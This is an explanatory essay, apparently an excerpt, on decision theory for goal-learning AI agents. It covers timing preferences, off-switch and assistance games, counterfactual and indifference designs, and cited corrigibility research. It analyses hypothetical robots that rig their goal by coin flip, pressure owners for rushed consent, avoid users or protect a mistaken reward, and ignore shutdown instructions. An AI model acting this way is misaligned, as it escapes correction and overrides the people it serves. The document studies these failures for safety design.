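The evidence from people is mixed. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which about 40% of subjects were indifferent to when uncertainty was resolved. The experimenters also used each subject's measured attitudes to risk and time to predict what the subject would pay for early resolution under Epstein–Zin preferences. These predictions correlated negatively with what subjects were willing to pay.

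Lu and colleagues studied the records of Harold Zuercher, a manager who decided when to replace bus engines. Replacing an engine has a known immediate cost and resolves the uncertainty about its failure sooner than keeping it does. They rejected the hypothesis that he was indifferent to when this uncertainty was resolved, and their estimates suggest that he preferred late resolution.

This counts against Epstein–Zin utility as a description of people. It is a weaker objection to using the formula as a machine's objective, because a machine that maximises the formula will have whatever timing preference the formula implies.

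A designer may find that preference hard to avoid. One would like an agent to be consistent over time, to have separate settings for patience and caution, and to be indifferent to useless early news. According to Kubler and colleagues, standard models can't provide all three in every situation. Ordinary discounted utility ties caution to patience, and the Kreps–Porteus approach generally brings in a timing preference. A third model, by Selden and Stux, separates the two attitudes and is indifferent to timing, but an agent that uses it may abandon its own plans. (The exponential utility of total return gets round the conflict by letting the agent's caution change with the date.)

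The conflict can be mild. Kubler and colleagues found conditions under which the Selden–Stux model is consistent for an investor deciding how much to save and which assets to hold. The main condition is that the certainty equivalent of the portfolio's return in each period does not depend on earlier events. When they relaxed this condition in a calibrated example with a risk aversion of 10, inconsistency reduced the investor's welfare by about 1% at elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and by about 4% at 1.5.

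Over an endless run, the recursive utility formula may not even define a value. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (Montrucchio and Stanca, 2026) gives conditions for a solution to exist and be unique. In a classic model of an economy that moves between high and low growth, raising the growth rates by about 5% leaves one high-elasticity version without a solution. With an elasticity of exactly 1, a model with rare disasters can have several solutions. The household robot avoids these problems because its day ends, so it can calculate its value backwards from the last hour.

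### When the odds are unknown

So far the robot has known the odds of each answer. It might instead be unable to settle on a single probability, or might not trust the one it has. Economists call this ambiguity. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, asks which kinds of caution about ambiguity leave an agent indifferent to when it learns the answer.

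He considers agents whose value is V = r + g × I(V′), where I is a certainty equivalent that allows for the agent's distrust of its probabilities. For a prize X two steps away, early resolution is worth g × I(gX), and late resolution is worth g × g × I(X). These are equal if multiplying the prize by g always multiplies its certainty equivalent by g. When there are also rewards along the way, the agent stays indifferent to the timing only if adding a sure reward to the prize raises its certainty equivalent by the amount of that reward.

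Strzalecki proves that within this class only the maxmin model of Gilboa and Schmeidler passes. A maxmin agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its lowest expected value across the set. Ordinary expected reward is the special case in which the set contains a single distribution. Suppose the robot thinks the probability of T is between 30% and 70%, and it will earn 10 under T and 0 under C. Its lowest expected reward is 3, which is worth 2.43 now whether it hears the answer early or late.

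The risk-sensitive formula doesn't pass, and it has an interpretation in terms of ambiguity that helps to explain why. It gives the same value as an agent that considers every possible distribution p, starting from a best guess q, and looks for the lowest value of

E_p[V′] + (1/k) × R(p‖q).

R is the relative entropy, which measures how far p is from q and penalises excessive pessimism. The penalty doesn't grow with the stakes, so the agent uses more pessimistic probabilities for a large gamble than for a small one. If the uncertainty resolves before the prize arrives, the agent discounts the prize for the remaining delay, which makes the gamble smaller and the agent less pessimistic. Strzalecki shows that agents in a wider family of models with this kind of penalty also prefer early resolution, while agents in some other models prefer it only in certain cases.

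Maxmin removes the intrinsic timing preference, but it isn't a safe way to make a machine cautious about its goal if the learning process accepts a coin flip, because it gives the robot a different reason to flip. The owner's answer has unknown odds and is worth 2.43 to the robot, while a coin known to have a 50% chance of selecting T is worth 4.05. The robot would therefore prefer the coin even if it had to flip it just as the owner was about to speak.

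### Hints and complete answers

An owner may also reveal her wishes gradually. The robot might see a shopping list in the morning, overhear a phone call at noon and get a clear instruction in the evening. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies agents who don't care when they get an answer as long as it comes all at once, but dislike getting it in pieces. A student might want an exam grade as soon as possible and still prefer waiting for the whole grade to hearing the result of each question separately.

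Dillenberger describes an experiment by Bellemare and colleagues that suggests people react to gradual news. Each subject had to choose one amount to invest in every round of a three-round gamble. Those who knew they would hear the result after each round invested significantly less than those who would hear only the final total, although neither group could change its investment between rounds.

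In Dillenberger's model, an agent evaluates a two-stage gamble by replacing each possible second stage with its certainty equivalent, then valuing the first stage as a gamble over those amounts. If the agent maximises expected utility, splitting a gamble into stages doesn't change its value. Splitting can matter if the agent gives special weight to certainty, as many people seem to. Most people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility can't explain both choices, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

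Dillenberger proves that an agent always prefers complete answers to gradual ones if and only if it satisfies negative certainty independence. Under this condition, if the agent prefers a gamble to a sure amount, mixing both with a third gamble doesn't reverse its preference. Intuitively, making a sure amount uncertain can reduce its appeal but not increase it.

For a broad class of these preferences, splitting any gamble into enough stages can make it worth almost as little to the agent as its worst prize, even if the final odds stay the same. If a robot had such preferences, and one of its goals offered a much larger reward than the other, it would have reason to ignore its owner's hints while it sat on the charger. If its learning process accepted a coin flip, it would have reason to flip before the hints began, because one flip gives a complete answer. Hints could still be worth having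 once it started work, since it could act on them. Dillenberger finds that even when the agent can act on what it learns, full information is always the best kind if and only if the agent prefers complete answers, but a partial hint may be worse than none.

### Is it planning after all?

Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, question whether a seemingly intrinsic preference for the timing of information is really intrinsic. They describe someone who may get a large pay rise in several years. She can't save or borrow, so learning about it now can't change how much she spends, yet she still wants to know. She may have a use for the information that an economist can't observe, such as buying furniture that suits her future income or preparing herself mentally.

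They prove that any preference for early resolution that satisfies their axioms can be represented as if the agent took a hidden action after the early news and before the late news. The Kreps–Porteus preference for early resolution is a special case. The chord and the curve show why. Any convex curve is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and each line can stand for one hidden action, as each line in the earlier diagram stood for one of the robot's policies. An agent that hears early can pick the best line for the prospects it actually has, while an agent that hears late has to pick one line for the average of its possible prospects.

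An observer who sees only an agent's choices can't tell an intrinsic timing preference from planning with a hidden action. The designer of a simple agent has an advantage over the economist because she can read the agent's formula and its list of available actions. If the robot uses the risk-sensitive recursion and really can do nothing while on its charger, its timing preference comes from the formula.

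An early answer is unusable only if the agent cannot even use it to decide what to think about. One of Ergin and Sarver's hidden actions is the effort of making up one's mind. A student who must rank two schools would like to know first whether both are open to her, because otherwise she may work hard on a comparison that turns out not to matter. Similarly, a robot with limited computing power may have to prepare one plan for tidying and another for cooking while it charges. An early answer would save it from preparing a plan it will never use, so even a robot that maximises ordinary expected reward could prefer to get the answer early.

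The reason for the preference affects what would satisfy it. Running the whole admissions process earlier helps if the student wants to choose a home near her school. It doesn't help her avoid a needless comparison, because she would still have to rank the schools before knowing which were open to her. For that, she needs the other students to submit their rankings first.

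## When is it worth waiting for a slow human?

Suppose the household robot's owner has already decided whether she wants tidying or cooking, and only her decision counts. The robot then can't learn or change its goal by tossing a coin. It still has a reason to find out early, because it can work better once it knows what she wants. But it has to choose between asking her and acting on its best guess. How long it should wait depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could undo the mistake, and how reliable her answer is.

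### Asking before acting

Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describe this case. The game begins with a random draw of a parameter θ, which determines the reward function that the human and the robot share. Only the human sees θ, and neither can change it later, so the robot's learning process is uninfluenceable.

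Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that read this as a general taste for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. (The figure of 0.49 is invented.)

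Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can take the action, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off. She knows U, so if she is rational she allows the action only when U is not negative. Asking is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the robot's best choice without her is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to ask is the difference:

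Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

In an invented example, U is +4 or −2 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth 2 on average, because the human will allow the action if U is +4 and block it if U is −2, so the gain from asking, Δ, is 1.

Δ can never be negative, for the same reason that the gain from settling can't: max(U, 0) is a convex function of U.

However, the robot no longer has a reason to let a coin decide whether to act, because it would get half of 1 and half of 0, or 0.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch that a person presses with one that lightning might trigger. Lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so leaving the decision to it can't be better than following the robot's own best guess. The human's decision is valuable only because it depends on U.

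### How long to wait

The off-switch game has no delay. Suppose the owner takes n steps to answer and the robot discounts reward by 0.99 per step. Asking is then worth 2 × 0.99ⁿ, against 1 for acting at once. At 68 steps asking is still slightly better, at 1.010, but at 69 steps it is worth 0.9997. If the robot knows the answer will take 69 steps or more, it acts immediately.

The limit exists only because the robot expects acting to be better than doing nothing. If U were +2 or −4, acting would be worth −1 on average and doing nothing would be worth 0. The robot would then lose nothing by waiting, so it would wait however long she took.

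The robot may not know when she will answer. If she has the same chance of answering at every step, the robot should wait as long as that chance is above about 1%, which means an average wait of up to 99 steps. This average can be longer than the longest fixed wait worth accepting, because an early answer gains more than an equally late one loses. The robot also has no reason to give up partway, since its prospects after 50 steps of silence are the same as at the start. But if it doesn't know how often she checks her messages, each silent step is evidence that she rarely does, so it may start by waiting and later decide to act.

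An impatient robot of this kind acts because it estimates that the action is worth 1 on average, but it hasn't settled its goal and remains just as unsure whether U is +4 or −2. If another decision depended on the same fact, it would still want its owner's answer. It has no reason to keep her quiet, unlike the robot that flipped a coin under an overridable rule, which was worse off when its owner spoke.

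### Actions that can't be undone

The robot's decision to act while it waits should depend on whether it can reverse the action. In another invented example, the robot can brighten the kitchen. Each step of extra light is worth 0.04 if the owner wants light and −0.02 if she prefers shade, and the two are equally likely. The example lasts 100 steps, her answer takes 20 steps to arrive, and there is no discounting.

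If the robot can brighten the room by opening a blind, it should open it now and close it again if she objects. That is worth 1.8, against 1.6 for leaving the blind closed until she answers. If the only way to let in more light is to cut down a tree, cutting it down now is worth 1 and waiting for her answer is worth 1.6. The robot should then leave the tree standing until she answers, for any wait of less than 50 steps.

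Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described this effect in 1974 in papers on irreversible decisions such as the development of wild land. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis uses the term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains in information by putting off an irreversible commitment. If the robot ignored the coming answer, it would cut the tree down after the 20-step delay anyway. It would value the delay at 0.8 and cutting now at 1, so it would prefer to cut now. The prospect of an answer adds 0.8 to the value of the delay, and this added 0.8 is the quasi-option value. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that it differs from the value of the information in the decision as a whole, which here is only 0.6, because the answer raises the robot's best score from 1 to 1.6.

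The effect occurs even if the robot doesn't dislike risk, but it depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whatever the decision-maker does. But an owner may not know whether she likes a brighter kitchen until she sees one, so pruning a single branch might get an answer sooner than waiting would.

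Waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, for example if a storm may bring the tree down on the house. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the decision to hand over to a person as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent that carries on may learn whether it needs help but risks doing something irreversible first.

### Wrong answers and costly questions

So far the owner has always answered correctly. Suppose instead that she answers wrongly with probability e. Before discounting, asking is now worth 2 × (1 − e) from the good actions she allows, minus e from the bad ones she allows, or 2 − 3e in total. Her answers are worth having only if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

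| Owner's answers | Value of an immediate answer | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, free to ask | 2 | 68 steps |
| Wrong 10% of the time, free to ask | 1.7 | 52 steps |
| Wrong 10% of the time, and asking costs 0.2 | 1.5 | 34 steps |
| Wrong a third of the time, free to ask | 1 | none |

(These figures follow from the invented example with a discount of 0.99 per step.)

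Once her error rate, e, exceeds one third, the robot would also act despite her refusal. If she refuses, the action is still worth +4 with probability e and −2 otherwise, an average of 6e − 2, which is positive when e is above one third. So a robot that stops asking because she makes too many mistakes would also ignore her if she objected without being asked.

An agent may be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch because the car is confident about what to do and the child's judgment is poor. Their more general model is a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. A robot that is certain of U, the value of its action to the human, gains nothing by asking such a person and may lose by it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM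 Agents* gives the corresponding rule for deferring to an expert: an agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus whatever is lost by asking. The cases where the agent is most uncertain aren't necessarily the ones to hand over, since the expert may be just as unsure.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax the assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time. ("CIRL" is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible robot is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and has two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. If the robot proposes the first and the human tells it to switch off, it will stay on and propose the second. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because she can then reject an action without ending the game. Penalising questions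 causes a problem that is harder to fix, because the best robot will then sometimes act without asking. However, Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want a robot that always asks, such as a household assistant that asks whether it should switch off before it picks up each mug.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that incurs a fixed penalty each time it looks at its reward. When it chooses repeatedly among options with fixed average rewards, its best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good. If looking isn't worth the penalty now, it will be worth even less next time, because the agent will know no more and will have fewer rounds left in which to use what it learns. The agent may therefore spend most of its run with some doubt about its rewards that it no longer tries to reduce. Krueger and colleagues assume that answers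 arrive without delay and leave slower ones to future work.

The first few questions reduce errors the most. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an agent that receives ambiguous requests in a fixed share of its rounds. If it never asks before acting, its errors grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous rounds. If it asks k well-chosen questions, each with m equally likely answers, the chance of error in such a round is at most m⁻ᵏ. Three yes-or-no questions lower this bound to one in eight, and a fourth lowers it to one in sixteen.

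When asking questions takes time or other resources, the agent also cares about the order in which it learns things, like the student who wanted to know which schools were open to her before she compared them. *Costly information acquisition and the temporal resolution of uncertainty* (Pennesi, 2015) shows that this preference, unlike an intrinsic preference about when to learn things, disappears if the agent will have no choice of action, because nothing it learns could then change what it does.

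### Asking while there is other work to do

An agent with other work can do it while waiting for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and can also submit a question. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

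A failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be in the records at all. Suppose there is an even chance that it is there, and that each search would then find it half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 25%, the second with probability 17% if the first fails, and the third with probability 10% if both fail. (The odds are invented, and the formula is theirs.)

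Wang and colleagues found that having more independent work can make it better for an agent to ask the human sooner. Searching for the answer takes time away from that work, whereas the agent can keep working while it waits for the human. The agent can also withdraw its question if a search succeeds first.

When several agents share one human, the best time for one to ask depends on what the others need. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18–31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents handling purchases. Wang and colleagues assume that the human's answers are always correct and that the agents know their odds of finding the information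 themselves.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without her approval. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

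| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, so the assistant can safely act on what it knows. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes an optimal assistant ask less often.

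A robot may also fail to ask because it expects the answer to be useless. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot can only go ahead or ask. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which makes the grab worth −840 on average. The supervisor can't see this. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30% and values a safe grab at 430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve the grab. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead. If they both understood a question as a warning, she would stop the grab. Asking would then be worthwhile if the robot thought there was more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that her priorities would lead her to stop it.

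The off-switch game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### Hurrying the owner

Even a robot that can't choose its goal may want its owner to answer faster. Suppose that a considered answer takes her 40 steps and is always right. If the robot presses her, she answers at once but is wrong one time in five. By the earlier formula, the quick answer is worth 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the considered one is worth 2 × 0.99⁴⁰, or 1.34. So the robot presses her. If she needed only 30 steps, the considered answer would be worth 1.48 and the robot would let her think. (All the figures here are invented.)

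This trade is reasonable if the discount factor of 0.99 describes how much the owner minds delay, since the robot already counts the extra errors from quick answers as losses. But a designer may have chosen that number for mathematical convenience, in which case the robot will rush the owner more than she would like.

A worse problem arises if the learning process gives a quick answer the same authority as a considered one. The robot then values the quick answer at 2, although the resulting action is worth only 1.4 to the human on average. It will press her for a quick answer even if she needs just one step to think, when her considered answer would be worth 1.98. This gains the robot 0.02 by its own count but leaves her 0.58 worse off on average.

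Her considered view was fixed, but the goal now depends on whether the robot pressed her, so the process has become influenceable. It can easily be riggable too. If people under pressure say "go ahead" 80% of the time whatever they want, the robot credits itself with 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for rushing her. The true value to her is 0.8, which is less than the 1 she would have got if the robot had acted without asking. In this case her consent is not evidence of what she wants, but the robot still has an incentive to collect it.

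### Are assistance games immune?

In a true assistance game, the robot can't gain by treating a rushed answer as the truth, because its score depends on θ, not on what the human says about θ. People argued at length under Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) about whether this protects humans in practice. Armstrong had claimed that a robot in an assistance game would manipulate people into confirming whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

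Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would do this. Suppose a robot can make a person say that they like death. If the robot understands that its action caused the statement, it won't treat the statement as evidence, and if it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to take the action to get the statement. The robot benefits from manipulation only if its designer makes the person's values depend on what the robot does, or directly specifies how the robot should update on what people say. Christiano thought nobody would do either.

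A commenter called jessicata gave the example of a robot that thinks there is a 40% chance that heroin would be worth 5 to a person and a 60% chance that it would be worth −5. The robot believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. It won't give the person heroin, because it expects a loss of 1 and would learn just as much without doing so.

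She then tried to reconstruct a robot that would behave as Armstrong feared. It would use one model to predict what people say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first model predicts, correctly, that anyone given heroin will say they like it, while the second still treats the statement as 80% reliable. The robot then expects to end up 73% sure that the person likes heroin, and it values giving them the drug at about 2.3. (This applies her formula to her numbers.) She objected that this wasn't an assistance game and that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed such a design.

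Armstrong said this wasn't his argument either. His robot assumes people are perfectly rational. It predicts that a person forced to take heroin will ask for more, and concludes that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. That taste is a fixed fact in the robot's model, so the two models don't conflict.

In this version, Christiano seems to be right that the robot isn't manipulating its learning process, which remains uninfluenceable, but the person still gets the heroin. A fixed θ removes the incentive to change the answer. The robot does harm because its model of how people's behaviour reveals θ is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of such errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating an irrational person as noisily rational can mislead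 a robot so badly that it would do better to keep its initial beliefs.

A robot's wrong model of a person can also prevent her from correcting it. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. For the shape she wants, her only good move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The robot assumes that she ignores it and makes good moves. If it starts with probability b for her shape, a block at the side raises the probability only to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.3, the probability rises to 0.46, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, no move she makes can prevent this.

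Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes the human chooses her moves partly to inform it. The robot can then infer that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed a block on top to avoid confusion, so it learns which shape she wants from a single block at the side. They prove that this works for a particular class of assistance games. In those games, a better model of the human prevents mistakes and also removes most of the wait.

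Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an error in the reward function itself. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer mistakenly writes a plus sign instead of the minus. The risky action then looks better than the safe one for either value of θ, so nothing the human says about θ can change the robot's choice, and it ignores even an instruction to shut down. In half of those cases, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, which is more than the human can recover when the most she can get is 2. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar problems. With a discount of 0.9 per step instead of 0.99, the robot that was willing to wait 68 steps for its owner would wait only 6.

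One commenter under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* accepted these difficulties but thought they were the only ones. In the commenter's view, a robot could refuse to be switched off and still do what people want if its prior included the true reward function and it interpreted its evidence correctly. The commenter doubted whether a designer could ever guarantee those two conditions.

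*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the different objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is not the same as being unsure whether they have one. An owner who hasn't made up her mind has no fixed θ, and her answer may depend partly on when the robot asks, how it words the question and how long it lets her think.

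## Can the pressure be designed away, and at what cost?

The household robot flips a coin because its learning process lets the coin set its goal. The most direct remedy is to make the goal depend on something that neither the robot nor the coin can change. This can be the owner's decision, if she has already made it. Otherwise, a designer can use what she would have said if the robot had behaved in some fixed way.

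### What she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a third version of their envelope example. Suppose an agent must maximise whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, which the agent never has to follow. For each environment μ, the agent works out which complete histories h the default would lead to, applies the original learning process to each of them, and averages the results:

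P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The agent then uses its real history only as evidence about which environment it is in. This is what makes a process uninfluenceable, so the construction always produces one.

The household robot's default could be to leave the switch alone and wait. The owner would then say "tidy" in one environment and "cook" in the other. A coin is equally likely to land either way in both environments, so the robot's odds are still even after a flip. It gains nothing by flipping, just as when only the owner's real answer counts.

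The robot would still gain 0.5 by learning her answer an hour early, so the planning pressure remains, but now the robot can relieve it only by getting real evidence. If it can predict her answer, it doesn't need to ask, which is why the counterfactual agent in the gridworld went straight to the money. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this wish for information can itself cause harm, for example if an uninfluenceable agent interrogates its user by force.

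*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the method to a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot can give a visitor an adult's wristband, refuse one, or check the visitor's ID, which loses it 1 point. Half the visitors are adults, and judging by looks is right two times in three. There is a 1% chance that a human checks the visitor afterwards, corrects any mistake and takes 1 point from the robot. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving a customer who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving one who doesn't. It scores about 0.5 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore gives everybody a wristband and sells alcohol to teenagers.

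In the counterfactual version, the robot earns 1 for serving a customer who would have had a wristband if the robot always checked IDs. Giving a teenager a wristband doesn't change what a check would have found, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy of always checking IDs scores very badly, averaging −1 per visitor, but the robot only has to work out what that policy would have led to.

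### What the counterfactual costs

The designer has to choose the default. "If nobody had switched the agent on" works for the envelope but not for the household robot, because the owner has no reason to choose a task for a robot that is switched off. *Stratified learning and action* suggests a much more active default, in which the agent does nothing but study human values. The real agent never has to carry out this study, but it maximises human values as the study would have estimated them. If relentless questioning would have worn people down, the goal is whatever they would have said once they were worn down. Everitt and colleagues prefer a default that influences the user as little as possible.

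The agent also has to estimate something that never happens. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the way the user revises the goal is stable and is the same in the real and imagined cases. That is an advantage over assistance games, where the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn from data how a person's behaviour reveals her wishes. The designer has to specify that instead. Both approaches can take a lot of computing power. Armstrong and colleagues add that a designer must define the terms of the counterfactual, such as "asking" and "parent", in a way the machine can apply.

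The biggest drawback is that the owner can no longer change the robot's goal while it runs. Suppose she would have said "tidy" under the default, where the robot waits at the door. The robot has actually started work, and seeing it clear the table reminds her that guests are coming, so she asks for dinner. The robot keeps tidying because it follows what she would have said under the default. Everitt and colleagues list such ignored updates among the drawbacks of counterfactual agents, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is not useful if people want control in the actual world. This is hard to avoid because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process therefore has to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise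 could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a method for designers who want a real event to direct the agent. At the bar, the robot's reward for serving would count only for visitors whose ID a human had checked. The robot usually can't tell who has been checked, so it treats every visitor as if they had been. It gains nothing by giving a teenager a wristband, because in the cases that count, the human has already taken the wristband away. This works only while the robot can't rule out a check. If it learned that nobody had checked a certain customer, its reward would no longer depend on whether it served them.

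### Compensating the robot for a change of goal

Indifference methods leave the learning process as it is and change how much the agent gains from a new goal. Armstrong presented an "indifferent" agent in 2015 as a way to avoid the manipulation of value selection entirely. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, an agent whose goal changes from R to R′ receives a single corrective reward at that moment:

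C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the best total the agent could have expected if it had kept its old goal, and V(R′) is the total it expects under the new one. The correction therefore brings its expected total to V*(R), whatever the new goal is. Before the change, the agent acts as if its goal will never change. Afterwards, the correction has already been made, so the agent pursues R′.

At the start of the eight-hour day, the robot's goal is an even mixture of tidying and cooking, so working on either task has an expected value of 4. If it flips a coin at once, its new goal is worth 8 and the correction is −4, for a total of 4. If it waits an hour for its owner's answer, the new goal is worth 7.5 on average and the correction averages −3.5, which again totals 4. If it never gets an answer, it also scores 4. The correction therefore removes both the gain from flipping the coin and the robot's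 incentive to learn.

This is still better than scoring every plan by the present estimate, which gave a robot that could scrub the kitchen for 0.6 an hour a reason to avoid its owner. A compensated robot scores 4.8 for the day whether or not she speaks to it, so it doesn't hide from her. But it won't make any effort to reach her. If she speaks to it only when it phones, and the call takes a few seconds of working time, it will scrub all day. That day is worth 4.8 to her, whereas a call first thing in the morning would have made it worth nearly 8.

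The compensated robot also won't prepare for its new goal. If it plans to scrub all day, it has no reason to buy groceries in case she asks for dinner. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to using indifference to stop an agent resisting shutdown. Such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

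Penalising the robot only when its average goal shifts would remove the gain from steering and keep the incentive to ask the owner, but it would also leave the robot free to settle its goal by coin flip. If the robot sets its switch to "tidy", its plan to tidy all day is worth 8 under the new goal but only 4 under the old mixture. The designer deducts the difference, so the robot gains nothing. An immediate answer from the owner is equally likely to be "tidy" or "cook", so it doesn't shift the average, and the robot keeps the full 8. A fair coin doesn't shift the average either, so flipping one also scores 8. The answer and the coin flip both turn an even mixture into one definite goal, with the same odds. A rule based only on the robot's estimates can't tell them apart, so the designer needs a rule based on where the change came from.

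Corrective rewards have practical weaknesses too. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the designer must calculate them from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. If the robot thinks a day of tidying is worth 8 and the designer uses 7, the correction is −3 instead of −4, and the robot gains 1 by changing its goal. Corrections are also unstable, because an agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting its own correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal to make the correction more stable. But if the designer subtracts only 99% of it, flipping the coin scores 4.08 and waiting for the owner scores 4.075, so a hundredth of the original pressure returns.

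### Scoring plans by the current goal

A designer can have the agent score its plans with its current reward function, which has much the same effect and doesn't require calculating a correction. Everitt and colleagues study such designs with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. The incentive may be absent even when there is such a path.

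In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares to change its reward settings itself.

| Design | How it treats the user and the settings | What it gathers |
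|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both rocks and diamonds to earn reward | Both |
| Current reward function, foreseeing later changes | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings | Diamonds |
| Direct learning, as in an assistance game | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
| Counterfactual learning | Predicts the correction the user would have made | Diamonds |

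The second and third agents both score the future by their current function, so neither gains by rewriting it to make reward easier to earn. The second knows that a different function would lead it to act differently later, and that its current function would rate those actions poorly, so it protects the current function, including the mistake. On its diagram, a path runs from its present action through its later reward function and later action to the reward it cares about now. The third plans as if its current function will govern everything it does from now on. This breaks the path, so it has no reason to protect or change its function.

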